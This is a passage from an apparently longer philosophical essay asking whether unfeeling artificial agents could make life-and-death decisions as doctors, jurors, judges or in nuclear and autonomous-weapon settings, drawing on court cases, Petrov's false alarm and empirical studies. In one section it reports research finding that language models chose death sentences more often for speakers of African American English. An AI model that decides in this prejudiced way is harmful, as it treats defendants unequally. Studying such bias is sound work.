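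A robot's looks can also affect how people judge its decisions. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) showed 624 people a photograph of a human or of one of four robots, then described how that agent had resolved several dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. People condemned the sacrifices more when a creepy-looking robot made them than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot did. Yet of the four robots, they attributed the most mind to the creepiest. If people objected to machines only because machines seem mindless, they should have objected to that robot least.

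### Why disapproval is not enough

A preference for human doctors could be a prejudice. If a survey found that most patients would rather have a male surgeon, that would not show that men make better surgeons or that hospitals should stop hiring women. There is reason to suspect prejudice against robots too, because a robot's face affects how people judge its decisions, and its face has nothing to do with whether Andy should live.

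The preference may be well founded, either because machines are less reliable or because they can't give Andy's family something the family has reason to want. The experiments measured people's disapproval and identified some of the things that change it, but we need an argument to determine which of people's reasons are good.

The people in the experiments were also strangers rating a story on a website. They were not Andy and did not have to live with the decision. His family's distrust of a machine would count for more, since it could make his death harder for them to bear. A hospital might reasonably give them a human doctor for that reason alone, as long as it recognised that the reason would no longer apply if families came to trust machines.

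Experts disagree about this, as the public does. For *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 people who develop, study or regulate self-driving cars about whether a car should make decisions that kill someone. Some objected that a car has no gut feeling, emotion or empathy, and one found the idea of a machine with a moral compass "just weird". Others would prefer the machine to a human driver, a few of them only if they could see how it reached its decisions. The interviews were open-ended, so they show what reasons experts give, but not how common each opinion is.

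Two of those reasons are relevant to Andy's case. Sixteen of the experts said that a car's decision comes from somewhere else, usually from its designers. If so, a designer who can feel has already made part of the decision about Andy, for instance by choosing how small a chance of recovery counts as hopeless. But she knew nothing about him when she made it, so she is a poor substitute for a doctor who can talk to his sister.

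Some experts also disliked the idea that every car would do the same thing, whereas human drivers would each decide differently. One of them thought this variety was good. In a hospital, whether variety is good depends on where it comes from. Two patients with the same injuries should be treated differently if one wanted to live no matter what and the other didn't, but not because one doctor is religious and the other is tired. A machine that ignored patients' wishes would remove both kinds of variety, while one that took their wishes into account could keep the variety that comes from patients and remove the variety that comes from doctors.

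### A doctor who feels less at the time

People who want a doctor who feels don't usually want one who bursts into tears. A doctor who has worked in intensive care for twenty years often reacts less to the sight of an injury than a visitor would, and this can help. If every cry of pain upset her as much as it would a stranger, she might hurry a procedure or avoid the patient. A doctor who can't bear to see Andy's sister cry may put off telling her that he won't wake up, and she may then spend months hoping he will.

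So those who decide well may feel less while deciding. That weakens the idea that feeling something during a decision improves it. It also makes the artificial doctor seem less strange, since it would always be as calm as the experienced doctor reading the scans.

However, the experienced doctor differs from a machine that has never felt anything, because she had years of stronger reactions before she learned to control them. She may have learned from them what to look for. As with the patients whose brain damage came in adulthood, we can't tell from her good judgement now whether she could have acquired it without those reactions. She can also relax her control, and may be calm while she examines Andy but visibly moved an hour later when she sits down with his sister.

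Calm can also be dangerous, because a doctor who has got used to pain may start to underestimate it. This would matter less for Andy, who probably feels nothing, than for the man who is suffocating and begging for help, whose distress is the reason to act quickly. An artificial doctor would not get used to his pain, but it would not find it hard to watch in the first place. Both doctors would need another safeguard, such as a rule that they regularly ask him how bad the pain is and act on his answer.

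### The doctor, the patient and the family

Semler thinks we can be indifferent between human and artificial doctors in some settings but not others. For a single appointment or a screening, we plausibly need only a competent moral agent. A woman who has her eyes checked once a year may never see the same optician twice, and would lose little if the next one felt nothing. During a long illness, she might want a doctor who relates to her emotionally and feels how serious her situation is, even if the medical advice would be the same. If the treatment failed, she might also want to be angry with someone her anger could affect.

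Semler lets the patient's own preferences count. A patient who values relationships highly might have reason to prefer a human even for a single visit, and one who cares only about competent moral judgement might have reason to prefer a machine even for years of treatment. Patients can then weigh for themselves how much they want a doctor who feels, so there is no need to find one rule for everybody.

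Andy's case doesn't fit this distinction well. He has needed care for five years, which is long-term treatment, but he has been unconscious the whole time. He may never have spoken to the doctor who now has to decide about him. She can care about him, but he can't know that she does, so they don't have the kind of relationship Semler describes. The decision to end his life happens only once, like a screening, but it is far more serious than most of what happens in a long illness. If we still want a human to make it, the length of the treatment can't be the reason.

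Andy also cannot tell us which doctor he would prefer, though he could have done so in advance. A living will might state when to stop treatment, whether a machine may take part in the decision, and who should speak for him. People with strong views about who or what should decide would be wise to write them down, because a preference predictor would have even less evidence about this than about ventilators.

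Without such instructions, the relationship that matters most is between the doctor and the family. Andy's sister has perhaps known this doctor for five years. She needs someone who will explain the prognosis as often as she asks, notice when she has stopped taking it in, and not rush her. A merely cognitive agent could do all this, and might be more patient. But she may also want the doctor to be sorry and to miss Andy, which is natural if they have both sat by his bed for years.

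Andy's doctor can miss him without making the prediction herself, just as the doctor who mourned Carl didn't have to rank the liver patients. A system could estimate Andy's chances and help his sister work out his wishes, and the doctor could discuss both with her and take responsibility for switching off the ventilator. The doctor must be free to disagree with the system, or she will only be delivering its decision. If people react as they did in the experiments, some families will still dislike the machine's part in it. They should be able to ask for a second human opinion.

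### Seeming to care

Chatbots complicate the matter because they can sound as if they care. In some comparisons, people have rated a chatbot's written answers to patients' questions as more empathetic than a doctor's. One reason may be that a doctor answering many messages at the end of a shift will often be brief, while a chatbot can write a long, kind answer as easily as a short, curt one.

Such ratings measure whether the words seem empathetic to a reader, not whether the writer felt anything. A doctor who wrote only two lines may still have felt for the patient, and a warm message can come from a company that doesn't care about the recipient.

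The words can still do good. If a clear and gentle message helps Andy's sister understand that she isn't killing her brother, her relief is real whoever wrote it. For someone who has to wait two days for a doctor to ring her back, a chatbot that answers at three in the morning may be much better than nothing. It could also tell her many comforting things that are true, such as that her doubts are common or that she has listened carefully to what Andy wanted.

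But if the program feels nothing, it can't truthfully say that its heart goes out to her, just as the artificial commander couldn't truthfully say that it felt terrible. A doctor who says this without meaning it is also insincere, but she could have meant it. Like Ernie, Andy's sister may mind a good deal if she later learns that the doctor whose kindness she remembers was a program.

The hospital can avoid deceiving her by telling her whether a chatbot or a person is writing. If she then chooses the chatbot because it is available at any hour and does not get impatient, she has not misunderstood anything. She may instead prefer two clumsy sentences from someone who knew Andy and is sorry that he is dying, and the hospital should not refuse her because the chatbot writes better.

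## Juries, judges and the death sentence

A doctor who switches off Andy's ventilator is trying to do what Andy would have wanted, whereas jurors who vote for a death sentence are usually choosing death for someone who wants to live. American courts have had to decide how much the jurors' feelings may count.

In June 1974, four men robbed a convenience store in North Carolina, and one of them shot the cashier dead. James Tyrone Woodson was keeping watch in the car. He had been drinking heavily, and Luby Waxton, who the prosecution said fired the shot, had hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him sober up and come along. The other two robbers pleaded guilty to lesser offences, and the one who had gone into the store with Waxton got 20 to 30 years in prison. Woodson insisted that Waxton had forced him to take part, and refused to plead guilty to anything. The jury convicted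 him of first-degree murder, which carried an automatic death sentence in North Carolina.

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court objected to letting juries decide without guidance who should die. North Carolina's legislators then made the death sentence automatic for first-degree murder. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), five of the nine justices voted to overturn Woodson's sentence. Two of them thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. The other three objected more narrowly to automatic death sentences. They pointed out that American legislatures had been abandoning such sentences since 1838, and that many juries had refused to convict plainly guilty defendants because they did not want them executed. Juries therefore still had discretion when the sentence was automatic, and a defendant's life depended on whether his particular jury was willing to disregard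 the law.

The three justices also held that whoever imposes a death sentence must first consider the defendant's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. Otherwise, they reasoned, the sentence cannot take account of "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind". According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life*, the ruling spared Woodson and 120 other prisoners, and Woodson left prison in 1993.

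This ruling is against automatic sentences, not unfeeling decisions in general. An automatic sentence is more like the UK's liver formula than like an artificial moral agent, because nobody is in a position to consider Waxton's threats. A merely cognitive agent could consider them, and could conclude that a drunken man who stayed in the car under threat of death should not die for what happened in the store.

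### "Mere sympathy"

Eleven years later, the Court had to decide whether a judge may warn jurors against sympathy. A California jury had convicted Albert Brown of raping and murdering a 15-year-old girl. At sentencing, the jurors heard thirteen witnesses on his behalf over three days. Relatives described him as peaceful, a psychiatrist said he had killed out of shame and fear about his sexual dysfunction, and Brown asked for mercy. The jurors sentenced him to death after the judge told them to weigh all the aggravating and mitigating circumstances, but not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public ..."

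California's highest court overturned the sentence because it thought Brown was entitled to the jurors' sympathy if the evidence aroused it. In *California v. Brown* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued for the majority that a reasonable juror would take the warning to cover only sympathy unrelated to the evidence, since otherwise the three days of testimony would have been pointless. He also thought emotions from outside the evidence were far more likely to turn jurors against a defendant than to help him.

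Justice William Brennan replied that ordinary jurors would take the instruction to mean that they must not feel sympathy. He argued that if "mere" allowed some sympathy, it should also allow some prejudice, which nobody believed. The prosecutor at Brown's trial had understood the warning broadly. He said Brown's relatives were trying to make him "appear human" and told the jurors to resist such feelings. In another California case, a prosecutor dismissed a defendant's military service in Vietnam as a "sympathy ploy".

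The two rulings are compatible if we distinguish feelings that the evidence supports from feelings that it doesn't. *Woodson* entitles a defendant to have the jurors consider anything about his life that might be a reason to spare him. *Brown* allows a judge to tell them to ignore feelings that no such evidence supports. Before *Brown*, the Court had overturned a death sentence because the judge had refused to consider that the defendant's mother was an alcoholic and his father had beaten him. A juror who feels sorry for that defendant because of the beatings is responding to the evidence, while one who feels sorry for him because he looks like her nephew is not.

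What this implies for a decision-maker without feeling depends on why the beatings matter. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority in *Brown*, thought they mattered because someone whose crime stems from a terrible childhood may be less culpable. She wanted the sentence to be "a reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime, rather than an emotional one. A merely cognitive agent could give such a response without needing a warning about sympathy.

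Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented, described sympathy and mercy as "human qualities that are undeniably emotional in nature". He thought jurors sometimes spare a defendant out of compassion rather than a reasoned judgment that the defendant deserves a lesser sentence, and that this was a valuable part of the system.

Some of the evidence about Brown fits Blackmun's view better than O'Connor's. Relatives said that when Brown was young he brought them presents and looked after his brothers and sisters. That hardly makes him less culpable for a murder he committed as a man, but it does show that there was more to him than the murder and that people would grieve for him. An artificial juror could count both as reasons for sparing him. But if a human juror may spare him even when she thinks the reasons, taken together, favour death, it isn't obvious what an artificial juror would be doing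 if it did the same, and its decision might look like a malfunction.

The justices did not have to decide whether someone incapable of sympathy could pass sentence, because every juror in these cases could feel it. One could argue from *Woodson* that a defendant is entitled to a sentencer who might have compassion for him, or from *Brown* that he is entitled only to have the evidence considered. The argument from *Brown* seems stronger, because the majority treated sympathy as something jurors may feel within limits, not something they owe the defendant.

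A single fair-minded machine would also be a poor substitute for twelve jurors, because different people are moved by different things. In most American states with the death penalty, all twelve jurors must agree on death, so one merciful juror can prevent it. If each juror independently has a 5% chance of being moved to refuse, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Twelve copies of the same artificial juror would all react alike, so the chance would stay at 5%. The difference would be smaller in practice because real jurors hear the same evidence and argue with each other, and a court could reduce it further by using twelve different systems.

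### Semler on artificial jurors

Semler thinks we should always prefer human jurors to artificial ones. She grants that artificial jurors would have the advantage of not being distracted by feelings about the defendant or the victim. But a jury does more than establish whether someone is guilty.

A jury is supposed to consist of the defendant's peers. An artificial agent is his peer in one way, since both are moral agents, but unlike him it can't be wronged. Semler concludes from this difference and the agent's lack of feeling that it can't relate to him as an equal member of the moral community. She accepts that a juror who loved the defendant might judge him badly, but she thinks jurors need the *capacity* for a genuine relationship with him.

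Requiring this capacity is a little strange, because courts exclude jurors who have used it, such as a defendant's sister. Semler's requirement makes more sense given how little jurors and defendants may otherwise have in common. A tourist on trial abroad may share neither a language nor a religion with the jurors, but he can still see them as people like himself, who have families and would hate to be in prison. He couldn't see twelve machines that way, however fairly they treated him.

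Semler also thinks that jurors who convict someone take part in blaming him, and that an agent without reactive attitudes such as resentment can't do this fully. This is less convincing for a conviction than for an acquittal. Twelve bored jurors who find a man guilty of fraud condemn him just as much as twelve angry ones would, because they are giving the community's verdict, not describing their own feelings. But a woman who has spent a year under suspicion of killing her child may want not just a correct verdict of not guilty, but one from people who would have been horrified by her if they had believed the charge.

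### Could the juror stand in the dock?

Semler's remaining objection is that an artificial juror could never change places with the defendant. She takes it from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), who, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, wanted a defence of human judgement that would hold even if machines judged more accurately than people. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to similar decisions themselves, a condition they call *role-reversibility*. A juror who could one day be a defendant judges with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and the community is then governing itself. On this view, robots could serve as jurors once they could also stand trial.

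Role-reversibility is meant to matter even if the machine would reach the same verdict. But human judges often hear cases of a kind they will never face themselves. A judge in a juvenile court is too old to appear there as a defendant. American immigration judges must be citizens, so they can't be deported, unlike the people before them. In English law, only a mother can commit the offence of infanticide, and the judge who tries her may be a man. If role-reversibility required a real chance of facing the same charge, these judges would be unsuitable.

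Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the judge only has to be subject to the same legal system. The man who tries the mother for infanticide could still be tried for murder himself, before a judge with the same powers. This reply is sensible, but it makes the requirement much weaker. A rich judge who sentences a homeless man for sleeping in a doorway meets it, because he is subject to the same law. But he may never think "there but for the grace of god", which is the attitude that makes the requirement attractive.

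The weaker requirement would still exclude a machine that has no interests. Legislators could make artificial agents liable to prosecution, but if nothing can be bad for the machine, its trial would be only for show. The requirement wouldn't exclude Chalmers's unemotional Vulcan, who has interests that a court could set back. She could be put on trial herself, although she couldn't resent the man she convicted. Role-reversibility therefore supports having jurors with something to lose, but only Semler's point about blame requires jurors who feel.

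Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is valuable for other things it helps to achieve, and that AI judges might achieve them without it. For example, a king who is above the law may be careless about how harsh he makes it, and we can make him more careful by making him subject to it. An artificial judge wouldn't be careless for that reason. If we could check that it was careful, we might not need to threaten it with the punishments it imposes.

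This works if the purpose of role-reversibility is careful and fair judgement. It works less well if the purpose is self-government, because even if a machine's verdicts are perfect, citizens are not judging one another. But they might have written the laws the machine applies and voted to install it, and most people already take no more part in criminal justice than that.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A juror who can imagine being in the dock may well be more merciful, but she will probably find this easiest when the defendant is like her. Like the people who moved Sheri up the waiting list, she may feel compassion for whoever happens to engage it. A lawyer's son who killed someone while driving drunk might get more of it than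 a stranger from a part of town she has never visited.

Mercy does less direct harm here than it did on the waiting list, where Beth missed out on a liver because the surgeon moved Dina up. Sparing one murderer doesn't condemn another. But if jurors regularly spare white defendants and not black ones, the black defendants have a serious complaint, though asking for the white defendants to be executed too wouldn't resolve it.

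### Judges, students and GPT-4o

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested whether sympathy for a defendant affects judges' decisions. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal by a man whom an international tribunal had convicted of helping others commit war crimes. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether earlier rulings supported the conviction. Judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man, although the defendant's character and background were legally irrelevant. The earlier rulings had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, however, the judges discussed the law and did not mention what the defendant was like.

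Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. Its decisions followed precedent and did not depend on whether the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the 31 judges had done. Posner and Saran changed its instructions to try to make it behave more like the judges, but this did not work. They call it a formalist judge, one who applies the rules and ignores everything else.

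Students also took part in the experiment, and they responded much as GPT-4o did. The students could feel, so a lack of emotion can't explain why they didn't favour the sympathetic defendant. Perhaps they had recently learned that good lawyers follow precedent and wanted to show that they could. GPT-4o might have learned the same thing from legal writing. The judges had years of experience deciding cases and may have been more confident about departing from earlier rulings.

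Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions of the case, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Judges in real appeals also have longer than 55 minutes, and they discuss the case with colleagues. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might treat a sympathetic defendant differently, especially if asked to choose a sentence instead of ruling on a point of law.

A more recent study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compared the sentences chosen by several language models with those chosen by judges. Since nobody knows what the correct sentence is, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark, and all the models came closer to it than the judges did. The researchers suggest that models could therefore sentence more accurately than judges if given suitable instructions.

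A model that stays close to the average sentence protects defendants from unusually harsh judges, but it also deprives them of unusually perceptive ones. Suppose five judges give a robber 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 years, an average of 5, and a model gives him 5. If the right sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by one year and the judges are wrong by 2.2 years on average. The robber would be wise to choose the model over a judge picked at random, who might give him 11. But suppose the judge who gave him 2 years was right, because she alone saw how frightened he had been of the man who planned the robbery. The model is then wrong by 3 years, which is no better than the judges' average error and worse than three of the five judges. If judges in general are too severe, the model will be too severe as well.

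According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner doesn't expect models to replace judges soon. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post based on his paper with Saran, recommends using AI to support human judges because human judgement has a unique value. A language model wrote the post, according to a note published with it.

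### Was it mercy or a mistake?

The federal judges may have been biased, or wiser than the model. A *Washington Post* column about the experiment, in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that bias and wisdom might be the same thing in this case.

In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum compares a merciful judge to someone reading a novel. The reader follows a character's life closely enough to see how he came to do something terrible, while still seeing it as terrible. The judge likewise finds the offender guilty, but considers how hard his circumstances made it for him to act well, and may punish him less severely than the law allows. Such mercy depends on knowing a good deal about the particular person being judged.

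By this standard, the judges' response to the war-crimes appeal doesn't look much like mercy, because they were deciding whether to uphold a conviction, not how severely to punish a guilty man. A defendant's good character doesn't make a legally sound conviction any less sound. The judges may have thought the appeal was close and given the sympathetic defendant the benefit of the doubt, but then they should have given it to the unsympathetic one too.

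The experiment also does not show that the judges were lenient. It compared two defendants and had no neutral version, so the judges may have been harsh to the man they disliked rather than kind to the man they liked. Rehnquist had this danger in mind when he said that stray emotions usually hurt defendants. Because the judges left the defendant's character out of their reasons, nobody reading the ruling could have challenged its influence. But when a judge openly states that she is reducing a sentence because the offender grew up in terror of his father, others can correct her if the story turns out to be false.

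So GPT-4o probably did better than the judges on this task. That doesn't mean GPT-4o would do better at deciding whether Woodson should live, where the law now requires the sentencer to look at his life. A judge who ignored sympathetic facts in that case would repeat the mistake the Supreme Court found in North Carolina's statute.

Mercy of Nussbaum's kind might not require feeling, either. She draws partly on the Roman philosopher Seneca, who recommended mercy to the emperor Nero but distinguished it from pity, which he considered a weakness. Seneca's wise man relieves other people's distress without sharing it, and he spares offenders because he understands human frailty and sees what good sparing them will do. An artificial judge could apparently do that. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also appeal to Seneca but conclude that no machine could be merciful.

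They could point out that Seneca's judge remembers that he has done wrong himself, and that a judge with no weaknesses would show condescension rather than mercy. Nussbaum, who thinks emotions are judgements about what matters, would also expect a good reader of someone's life to be moved by it. A reader who could summarise every chapter of a tragic novel but found nothing in it sad would seem to have missed something. But that depends on what understanding requires, which Véliz and Semler dispute. If an artificial judge noticed everything in Woodson's story that a compassionate judge would notice, and gave it the same weight, both would give him the same sentence.

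### When the judge's team loses

Judges' feelings can also come from outside the courtroom. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) examined 17 years of juvenile court records from Louisiana and found that judges gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Unexpected wins had no effect. The effect of losses came mainly from judges who had attended the university, and it was larger for black defendants.

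The details make coincidence less likely, since only a judge who cared about the team should have minded the defeat. Still, the finding comes from one state and one team, and researchers who search court records for odd patterns will sometimes find one by chance. A more famous result shows the need for caution. Israeli parole boards appeared to grant far fewer requests just before a meal break, and many people concluded that hungry judges are harsh. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before the break.

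If the football effect is real, it is a very clear case of feeling making a decision worse. A judge's feelings about a game are not mercy, and they don't help him notice anything about the boy in front of him. A machine doesn't follow football, so it wouldn't make that mistake, but it could make others that are just as arbitrary. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, asked several language models to sentence an imaginary murderer, given only something he had said. The models chose death more often when he spoke African American English than when he said the same thing in standard English. Those models are now old, but the finding shows that a system can be prejudiced without being angry. A court would have to test an artificial judge for such faults before relying on it.

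### A reason or a right?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that defendants, or anyone else, have a general right to a human decision. He considers whether such a right could be justified by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to treat people as individuals, or harm to others, and finds that none of these is enough. Humans often decide inaccurately, hurriedly and without giving their real reasons. He thinks people would usually gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If a calibrated system gives each of 100 prisoners a 30% chance of reoffending, about 30 of them will reoffend.

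This is a good standard for decisions that rest on predictions, such as whether to grant bail, but it is harder to apply to a death sentence. We can count how many released prisoners commit another crime, but nothing that happens after an execution will show whether the man deserved to die. The jurors in Brown's case likewise had no outcome against which to calibrate a judgement of how much his kindness to his family should count. Huq's proposal therefore leaves room for Semler's view that some decisions should stay with humans.

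But Semler's arguments give us only a reason to prefer human jurors, which is weaker than a right to have them. Other considerations can outweigh a reason: if I have a reason to take the scenic route home, I should still take the motorway when my child is ill. Most such considerations are not supposed to outweigh a right, and a right also places a duty on someone else. If a defendant has a right to a human jury, the state must provide one even when a machine would be cheaper and somewhat more accurate.

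The case for human jurors depends heavily on how accurate they are compared with artificial ones. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) estimated that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Suppose artificial jurors could reduce this to 2%. For every 100 people sentenced to death, keeping human jurors would then mean condemning two more innocent people. It is hard to believe that the value of being judged by one's peers could justify that, especially to the two people condemned. If human and artificial jurors were equally accurate, that value might easily be enough reason to keep human jurors.

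A right to a human jury would let each defendant choose, since people can generally waive their rights. An innocent man might choose the machine because it makes fewer mistakes, and a guilty one might choose human jurors in the hope that one of them would pity him. But people would soon realize this and start to suspect anyone who asked for a human jury.

A court could avoid that problem by using both human and artificial jurors. An artificial juror could examine the evidence of guilt, and a defendant would face a death sentence only if it and all twelve human jurors found him guilty. The human jurors alone would then decide whether he should live. Some guilty people would escape conviction because the verdicts differed, and the jurors' mercy would still be uneven. But the artificial juror would give innocent defendants extra protection against the human jurors' mistakes, and guilty defendants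 could still ask the human jurors for mercy.

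## Autonomous weapons and the order to launch nuclear weapons

Jurors in a capital trial spend days or weeks in the same room as the person they may condemn to death, but a president could kill millions of people with a nuclear strike without seeing any of them. In 1981, the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher suggested a way to make the president look at one of the people the order would kill.

Fisher had experience with decisions under pressure, having been a pilot in the Second World War and an adviser to both sides during the Iran hostage crisis (Galchen, 2025, *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?*). *The Heart of Deterrence*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), quotes his proposal at length. A young officer follows the president with a case containing the codes needed to fire nuclear weapons. Fisher wanted to put the code in a capsule next to the heart of a volunteer, whom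 he calls George, and have George carry a butcher's knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill George with his own hands.

Fisher thought that military jargon distanced the president from what he was ordering. When he described his idea to friends in the Pentagon, they were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that he "might never push the button."

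### Which judgement is distorted?

The friends had a point. If a strike would kill ten million people, killing George as well makes it worse by one part in ten million. A president who would launch if the codes were in a case, but not if they were inside George, seems to give one death more weight than all the others. This resembles the surgeon's decision to move Dina up the list because of a photograph.

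However, the photograph helped Dina at the expense of Beth, whom the surgeon couldn't see. Sparing George would also spare the people in the target city, most of whom are as innocent as he is. Since sympathy tends not to grow in proportion to the number of victims, the president may have given their deaths too little weight before he looked at George. If so, his horror at the thought of George's death would correct that error.

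To tell which has happened, we need to know why the president stops. Suppose an aide offers to kill George for him. If the president accepts and launches, he only minded doing the stabbing himself, which was never a reason to spare the city. If he still refuses because he can't stop thinking about the people who live there, George has reminded him of a reason he already had.

Fisher's proposal might well restrain some presidents. Giving an order in a briefing room is like the impersonal dilemmas, which Koenigs's brain-damaged patients answered as other people did. Having to kill George first makes it more like the personal dilemmas, in which most people were more hesitant than those patients. The proposal would therefore restrain some presidents more than others, and the callous president we would most want to stop might kill George without much difficulty.

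The friends may also have been worried about deterrence. A threat to retaliate prevents an attack only if the enemy believes it. Fisher's president would be less likely to start a war in a panic, but an enemy who thought the president could never stab George might be more willing to attack. A machine that retaliated automatically would make the threat more believable, but it would also retaliate after a false alarm. So a president's horror of killing could encourage an attack if the enemy expects it to stop him from retaliating, but it could also save millions of lives when he has to decide whether to launch. Wellerstein thinks deterrence needs both cold logic and deep emotion, although the two are hard to combine.

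Wellerstein also describes a mid-1980s proposal by the physicist Owen Chamberlain that the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower should each send a relative to live in the other. Wellerstein sees this as a remedy for moral hazard, the temptation to gamble with what belongs to someone else. The leaders would be putting their own grandchildren at risk, so they wouldn't have to imagine the deaths of strangers.

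Neither proposal would work on a machine with no feelings or family. But such a machine might not need either proposal, since it could give the ten-millionth death the same weight as the first without having to look at anyone. Whether it did would depend on how its engineers had built it, and they could not check by watching for an emotional reaction.

### Williams on reluctance

Fisher wanted killing to be difficult for presidents even when it might be necessary. Bernard Williams gives a general reason for this in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978). Like Walzer, he accepts that politicians sometimes have to do wrong, but he argues that only those who are reluctant to do wrong when it is necessary have much chance of avoiding it when it isn't.

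Suppose a minister lies to prevent a run on the banks. If lying doesn't bother him, he may lie again to avoid an awkward interview, since the two lies will feel much the same to him. A minister who hates lying will look for an alternative both times. She will probably find one for the interview, but may still have to lie about the banks.

Her reluctance might also stop her from telling a necessary lie. How much this matters depends on how often such lies are necessary. A surgeon who hated amputating might let patients die, because surgeons don't usually consider amputation without good reason. A president, by contrast, is more likely to face a false alarm or panicking advisers than a situation in which killing millions of people would do more good than harm. So we should want him to be very reluctant to launch, even if he might be too reluctant in some rare case.

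Williams's argument doesn't show that reluctance has to be felt. Engineers could build a machine that searched for alternatives and required overwhelming evidence before doing anything terrible. It would be reluctant in every way that affects its decisions. But whoever controlled the machine might be able to make it less reluctant by changing a setting. Armies can also reduce soldiers' horror of killing, but this takes months of training and doesn't always work.

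### How Petrov recognised a false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov, who did not control any weapons, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. They would have had only minutes to respond. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

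Petrov explained his decision mostly by the data, as David Hoffman reported in *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999), although people often tell the story as one of human compassion overruling a heartless machine. Petrov had learned that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Ground radar showed no sign of an attack, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new.

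The number of missiles alone could justify serious doubt about the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm showing five missiles was 1 in 1,000. If every real attack would show five missiles, the alarm was ten times as likely to be false as real. If only one real attack in a hundred would, it was a thousand times as likely to be false. A merely cognitive agent could have reasoned this way without compassion.

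The satellite system couldn't question its own warning, because nobody had built it to check whether an attack with five missiles made sense. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish putting a machine in a morally charged situation from giving it a moral role. One of their examples is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves the decision to the operator. The Soviet system similarly supplied a warning and left Petrov to judge it. His case strongly supports having someone who can question a machine's output, whether or not they can feel.

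Feeling may still have played a part. The "funny feeling" in Hoffman's title sounds more like a hunch than compassion, and it may have reflected what Petrov knew about the system. But Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that he thought the odds had been fifty-fifty. If the alarm seemed that uncertain at the time, his doubts about the data don't fully explain why he reported it as false, and it mattered which mistake would be worse. His country would have lost a few minutes if he dismissed a real attack, but he might have helped start a nuclear war by confirming a false one. In later interviews he said he hadn't wanted to be responsible for a third world war.

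That is a moral reason, and dread may have made it more forceful. But an agent without dread could also have seen that one mistake was much worse than the other. Petrov seems to have decided largely because he doubted the data, and partly because he was concerned about the consequences. There is little evidence that he acted out of sympathy for particular people.

### The child with a gun

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Some ships already have defences that can shoot down incoming missiles in much this way, but the moral dispute is mostly about weapons that attack people.

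Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because they can't feel compassion. It accepted that their freedom from fear and rage would be an advantage. But it described human emotions as one of the best protections civilians have, since a soldier who can identify with people will find it harder to kill them. If a child points a gun at a soldier, the law might allow the soldier to shoot, but he may think of his own children and try to capture the child or take another route. Human Rights Watch thought a robot in the same position might simply shoot.

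The soldier in this example risks his life to spare the child. A robot would risk only equipment, so its commanders could instruct it never to fire on children merely to protect itself. The example makes a stronger case for the soldier if the child is aiming at other people, but then one of them may die because he spared the child.

A rule about children won't cover every case. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus uses Walzer's example of a soldier who comes across a naked enemy. The enemy is a legitimate target, but he looks so vulnerable that the soldier may not want to shoot him. *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (Misselhorn, 2022) reports that Leveringhaus thinks a person's ability to hold back in such a situation is valuable in itself. Programmers could add a rule about naked soldiers, but they couldn't list every situation that might move someone to mercy.

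Misselhorn objects that mercy isn't always valuable. If killing a bank robber is the only way to free his hostage, a police officer may be wrong to let him leave with the hostage out of pity. Mercy would be equally misplaced in war if soldiers had a duty to kill, but Misselhorn argues that they don't. An attack on one convoy is unlikely to decide a war, and military necessity comes in degrees, whereas she thinks duties don't. She concludes that killing in war is at most permissible, so someone has to decide whether to do it and take responsibility for the decision.

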